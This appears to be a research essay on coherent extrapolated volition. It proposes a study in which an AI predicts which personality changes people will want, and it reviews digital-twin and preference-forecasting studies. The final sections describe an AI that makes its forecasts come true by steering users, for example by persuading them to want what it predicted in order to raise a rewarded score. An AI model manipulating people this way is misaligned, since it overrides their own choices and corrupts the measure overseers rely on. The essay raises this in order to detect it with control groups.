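Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the search for a common volition. They think CEV treats moral disagreement as the product of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They cite a story in Yudkowsky's essay in which religious fundamentalists are about to finish the first superintelligent AI. The fundamentalists imagine that an atheist had built it instead, and each side looks for arguments that would stop the other from imposing its morality. Both sides accept each other's arguments and agree on CEV.

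Leibo and colleagues think that real societies hold together without any such agreement because courts, legislatures and everyday norms keep disagreements about fundamental values from escalating. They follow the political theorist Michael Walzer, who held that each culture has its own detailed morality, which is not built on a shared human core. Its members can feel a breach of a local custom as strongly as a breach of a universally accepted rule. A morality that pleased everyone would have to leave out most of this detail. Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI developers to concentrate on managing conflict and keeping the losers of each decision engaged in society.

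Part of this criticism is too strong. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand theory of morality for everyone to discover, and he wanted the extrapolation to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes were too chaotic. If people would want courts and legislatures on reflection, CEV could recommend them. But it might then do little more than return the decision to the institutions that Leibo and colleagues already favour.

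Their alternative also has a weakness. They acknowledge that societies have regarded terrible practices, including slavery, as appropriate. Institutions can keep the peace on bad terms, and the people who suffer most may have no say. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to anticipate when people would look back on one of their customs with horror. People's wish to be better could help bring about that change.

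The evidence on self-change partly supports Leibo and colleagues here. People most want to be rid of worry, idleness and shyness, and few of their moral disagreements seem to depend on these. They also tend to want to keep their moral characteristics as they are. If two people who disagree about abortion became exactly who they say they want to be, they would probably be calmer and better organised but still disagree. If anything in CEV led them to agree, it would more likely be learning new facts or spending years together.

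## How self-change data could test an AI's extrapolation

Surveys of self-change could show that an AI has misunderstood someone, although they can't establish what it should value. Testing an AI this way is much easier than basing its values on people's wishes, which would require showing that the wishes have authority, concern values and can be combined. The test only requires the AI to predict something that people can later confirm or deny.

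If an AI can't predict what someone will want in six months, we have little reason to believe its account of what they would want if they were wiser. Even if its prediction is right, that account may still be wrong. Similarly, a cook can check an oven thermometer in boiling water without knowing how hot an oven should be for bread. She shouldn't trust it if it reads 80°C, but a thermometer that correctly reads 100°C may still be wrong at 230°C.

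An AI could understand Marta's values very well and still score badly, because over six months she might lose her job or fall in love, and the AI might foresee neither. Researchers can make the test fairer by comparing the AI with other forecasters who couldn't foresee these events. They can also tell the AI afterwards what happened to her, but not how she answered, and have it predict her answers again. If it still does no better than a crude rule, unexpected events no longer explain much of its bad score.

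### What researchers could check

Researchers can check an extrapolation only if somebody will eventually be in a position to say whether it was right.

| What the AI predicts | How researchers could check it |
| --- | --- |
| Which changes Marta will want in six months | Ask her then |
| Which changes she will have made | Compare new ratings, by her and by people who know her, with the old ones |
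| Whether she will endorse those changes | Ask whether she would undo them |
| What she would want if she knew a particular fact | Tell some participants the fact and ask them |
| What she would want if she knew everything relevant and had centuries to think | They couldn't |
| What humanity would want if people had grown up farther together | They couldn't |

The last two rows contain most of what distinguishes coherent extrapolated volition from a guess about how people will change by next summer. Even a ten-year study would not remove this difference. It would show how people change under ordinary influences, including advertising, illness and flattery, and an idealised extrapolation is meant to correct for some of these.

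### A test, step by step

The following design is an illustration.

1. In January, 1,000 adults rate their actual and ideal selves on the Big Five. They also rank the five traits by how much they want to change them, and explain why.
2. The AI reads each person's answers and predicts what she will say in July. It predicts her new ranking, her new ratings of herself, and which changes she would undo if she could. The researchers lock these predictions away.
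3. The participants predict their own July answers. Friends or relatives predict them too.
4. In July, the participants answer the same questions without seeing what they wrote in January. For each change they think they have made, they say whether they would undo it. Their friends or relatives rate them again.
5. The researchers score all the forecasts.

For example, Marta may rank emotional stability first among the traits she wants to change in January. The AI might predict that by July she will be a little calmer, be glad of it, and care most about becoming more extraverted. The researchers should score these predictions separately, because an AI could be good at predicting what people want but bad at predicting whether they achieve it.

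The AI's score means little without other forecasts to compare it with.

| Forecast | What it predicts for Marta | What the AI shows by beating it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | Her January answers again | It can predict change as well as repeat what she said |
| Population average | The typical July answers of other participants | It has learned something particular to her |
| Her own forecast | Whatever she expects | It can tell her something about her future that she didn't know |
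| Her informants' forecast | Whatever her friends or relatives expect | It adds to what people close to her can see |

A forecast of no change may be hard for an AI to beat, since average ideals hardly moved over three months in Krämer and colleagues' studies. Informants may be easier to beat, at least at predicting who wants to change. In Ackerman's research, informants' guesses about whether a student wanted to change were only weakly related to what the student said.

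Even a perfect forecaster would get some answers wrong, because people don't answer consistently. Some participants should therefore answer the July questions twice, about ten days apart. If they give the same answer 80% of the time, an AI that is right 72% of the time has done well.

### When almost everyone wants more

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 participants want to be more extraverted. A model that predicts "more" for everyone is right 90% of the time without using any information about individual participants. A second model, built to predict each person's answer individually, correctly identifies 50 of the 100 who don't want more, but wrongly puts 80 of the other 900 in that group.

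| | Always says "more" | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct about the 900 who want more | 900 | 820 |
| Correct about the 100 who don't | 0 | 50 |
| Share of all answers correct | 90% | 87% |
| Average of the accuracy in the two groups | 50% | 71% |

The second model scores worse on the usual measure, even though it is the only one that can distinguish the two groups. Averaging the accuracy in each group corrects this.

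Asking participants to rank the traits goes further, because "more" is no longer a possible answer. Five traits make ten pairs, and for each pair the researchers can check whether the forecast put the right trait first. Random guessing gets five pairs right on average. Suppose the rankings in July look like this:

| Ranking | Order, from most to least wanted | Pairs that match Marta's |
| --- | --- | --- |
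| Marta's own | extraversion, emotional stability, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness | 10 |
| Population average | emotional stability, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, openness | 6 |
| AI's forecast | extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness | 9 |

Rankings also have a base rate, because many people put the same traits near the top. Here the AI has to order more than six pairs of traits correctly, rather than more than five.

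The scoring method can also hide this problem. A model that gives everyone the average ranking of the five traits will match most people's rankings fairly well. But it gives Marta and her neighbour the same ranking, so its answers can't show which of them cares more about becoming calm. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore compares people with one another on each question. The study tested digital twins, which are language models that have read a person's earlier answers and try to respond as that person would. By this measure, the twins' answers correlated only modestly with the real people's, about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence. An earlier study reported a much higher correlation, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each participant.

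### Predicting what a person will answer

Language models can already predict many of an individual's survey answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues in which models read interviews with people and some of their survey answers, then predicted their other answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The researchers divided the models' accuracy by the participants' own consistency:

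normalised accuracy = share of answers the model gets right / share of answers the person repeats when asked again

The result was 86%. But *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that models given only demographic details, such as age and sex, reached 74%, so most of the score did not depend on the interviews. For a larger set of digital twins, based on 2,058 Americans, raw accuracy was about 72% and normalised accuracy about 88%.

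Giving a model more information about a person doesn't always improve its predictions. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small OpenAI model gave exactly the right answer 56 to 57% of the time when it was given people's full survey histories, and 62 to 63% of the time when it was instead given a representation that picked out which earlier answers mattered for the question.

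Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tried something closer to the proposed test. They had four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, read people's Facebook posts and fill in the Big Five Inventory-2 as each person would. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without any text. They were more accurate for people near the middle of a trait than for people at the extremes, a difference that an average score can hide.

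This would be a serious weakness in a test of change desires, because people who score low on a trait are often the ones who most want more of it. The problem should be smaller if the AI reads people's actual questionnaire answers. The four models are also well behind today's best ones. Still, researchers should report how well the AI does for the people it predicts worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, do this by tracking the worst-served 10% of user profiles as well as the average.

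### Predicting how a person will change

Predicting how people's answers will change is harder than predicting the answers themselves. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide perhaps the best design to copy in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*. They asked 1,034 American adults about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. They gave a language model each person's first answers, along with public news released before each later survey, and had it predict the later answers. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the surveys took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have learned the results.

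The model predicted changes in groups very well, including how far Democrats and Republicans would move apart. Across 14 such comparisons, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of .93. For individuals, the correlation was .089 after the researchers adjusted for where each person started. That correlation accounts for less than 1% of the remaining differences in how people changed.

The small figure was probably not due to chance. The researchers randomly swapped predictions among people with similar starting scores 1,000 times, and the real predictions did better than 999 of the swapped sets. A statistical model trained on the actual changes, using the same demographic and economic information, reached only .034. Adding psychological traits and financial vulnerability raised this to .168. People's moods about the economy may be hard to predict, and their wishes to change themselves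 might be easier because they follow from lasting traits.

Language models can also predict changes that are only random variation in their answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared pairs of answers that a model gave to the same question as the same imaginary person. With standard methods, one model switched to the opposite side of the scale in 15 to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for real people questioned ten days apart. A new method lowered that model's rate to 7%, while another model using the same method almost never switched. Researchers running the proposed test should therefore have the AI make each forecast several times, so that they can tell predicted changes from random variation.

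In *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), models filled in a personality questionnaire as imaginary people before and after life events. Earlier research had found that some traits tend to move in a definite direction after a given event and others don't. In the models' answers, both kinds of trait moved about equally often. The models seem to have predicted that a big event would change everything about a person.

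### HorizonBench

The closest existing data on people's forecasts of their own preferences come from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences in areas such as food, risk and planning from 1 to 7, and predicted their ratings for each later survey. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect.

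Li and colleagues examined 470 of these events that took place or were under way by the next survey. After 17.5% of them, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. With a threshold of one point, the figure is 70%. Some of this movement would probably have happened without the event, since people don't use a seven-point scale consistently. Comparing these events with ones that participants cancelled would help show how much.

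The researchers have released the forecasts so that others can test for projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. If the bias is strong, Marta's own forecast may be little better than a forecast of no change. But the sample was unusual, since nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87% reported jobs in data annotation or AI training.

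The language models in the study answered 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users rather than predicting these 160 people's ratings. Each simulated user had about six months of invented conversations. One user likes to explore ideas through Socratic questions. She becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but she mentions only the new job. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to pick the one of five replies that suits her. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually suited the old preference.

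The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations. The type of mistake is more informative than the scores. The models chose the outdated preference in 29% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

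The researchers also gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points, so the models had trouble inferring what the event meant for the user. Human annotators did better, though they had much less to read. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, at least two of three annotators chose the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions.

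HorizonBench tests whether a model draws the expected conclusion from an event, but another language model supplied that conclusion. A real chief executive might still love Socratic questions, even if a language model would predict otherwise. A test on real people would count her own answer as correct, however unlikely it was.

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model can predict which changes in personality someone will want, attain or endorse.

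### Whether people want an AI to extrapolate

An AI that passed the test could predict people's wishes, but people might not want it to act on the predictions. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, a survey by Beth Barnes, Marius Hobbhahn and a colleague published in March 2023, asked 1,000 Americans what instructions a very capable AI should follow. The participants considered a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot worker. They said how each AI should work and how far they would trust it under five kinds of instruction. *Aligned with who?*, a summary of the results, ranks the instructions from most to least popular:

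1. Consider many possible outcomes and choose the one the AI believes is best for society.
2. Ask a wide range of people what they prefer, or do what the AI believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think. These two were about equally popular.
3. Follow the values of the people using the AI.
4. Do whatever the company that made the AI wants.

The option about users who had a long time to think is the closest to extrapolation, and people preferred it to simply following users' values. People were fairly happy for a personal assistant to follow its user's values, but not for a government adviser to do so. The most popular option is hard to object to because it leaves open whose idea of the best outcome counts.

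Earlier surveys by the same team suggest why people like reflection. Participants considered seven ways of settling moral disagreements, such as democracy, expert debate and thinking for a long time. On average, they expected each to lead to the view they already held. They still mostly approved when the researchers told them to assume the opposite result. But they did not approve when the decision-makers were wise and benevolent AIs instead of people, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 results.

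All of these participants chose from the researchers' lists, and a list can make an idea more popular, as it did with openness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. The people who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

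The researchers could make the proposed test's question about extrapolation more concrete. After Marta gives her July answers, they could show her the AI's forecast and ask whether she would have wanted an AI to act on it in January. She would then be judging a specific description of herself, including its mistakes.

### Forecasts that come true because of the AI

The main threat to such a test is that an AI can make its forecast come true by influencing the person. Suppose an assistant expects Marta to lose interest in becoming sociable, and so stops suggesting that she go to parties. She goes out less, finds company more tiring and gives up. The forecast was right, but it might have been wrong if the assistant had kept suggesting parties.

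*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a simple experiment in which an AI's predictions became more accurate because people adapted to them. In each of five rounds, 201 people could take two boxes or only the second one. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise held nothing. The predictions were not real. The AI always predicted one choice for some players and the other choice for the rest. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

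The players had a good reason to adapt. If the AI always predicts that a player will take both boxes, the second box is always empty, and she earns nothing by taking it alone. The experiment therefore shows that a forecast can become more accurate because someone acts on it, as Marta's assistant did, but it doesn't show that a forecast can change what people want.

Other research suggests that conversations with AI can change preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had asked for a human. In a separate study of 981 people over 28 days, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations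 turned personal, as conversations about who someone wants to become do.

Asking people about their preferences can affect those preferences even without an AI. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them.

### A control group that would detect this

Researchers could detect the AI's influence by having it make a forecast for every participant but talk to only a random subset. If its forecasts are more accurate for the people it talks to, the conversations caused the difference.

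The control group should have no contact with the AI, because talking to an AI can change people even when it has no information about them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Some used a version that drew on earlier conversations or a survey, and others used one that had no information about them. Several changes, such as how close people felt to the AI, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. These changes would not have shown up in a comparison with a control group that also used an AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a more suitable trial. Of its 1,400 participants, some had 12 conversations with an AI over three weeks, while the control group only completed surveys at the beginning and end.

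It would also help to give the AI a forecast that contains no insight. A computer could pick one of each participant's three strongest wishes at random, and for some participants the AI would receive that wish as its forecast of what they will want most in July. This would be less troubling than pushing them towards a stranger's goals, because the AI would only be encouraging something they already wanted. The table gives invented figures for the share of participants whose strongest wish in July matched each forecast.

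| Group | AI's real forecast | Random forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never talks to the AI | 55% | 30% |
| Talks to an AI that has no forecast | 56% | 31% |
| Talks to an AI that has its real forecast | 70% | not compared |
| Talks to an AI that has the random forecast | not compared | 45% |

The AI could foresee only 55% of people's strongest wishes, as the first row shows, although the third row alone would suggest 70%. The random forecast contains no insight, yet its accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, so those 15 points must come from the AI's influence.

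The study would need about 160 people in each group to finish to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. In the PEACH coaching trial, 36% of those who began completed the final questionnaire. With similar losses, the researchers would have to recruit about 440 people per group.

Another group could answer the questions only in July. If its wishes differed on average from those of people who never talked to the AI, the January questions had probably changed what people wanted.

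The AI's official score should come only from people it never talked to. If a developer rewarded the AI for accurate forecasts about its own users, it could raise its score by persuading them to want what it had predicted.
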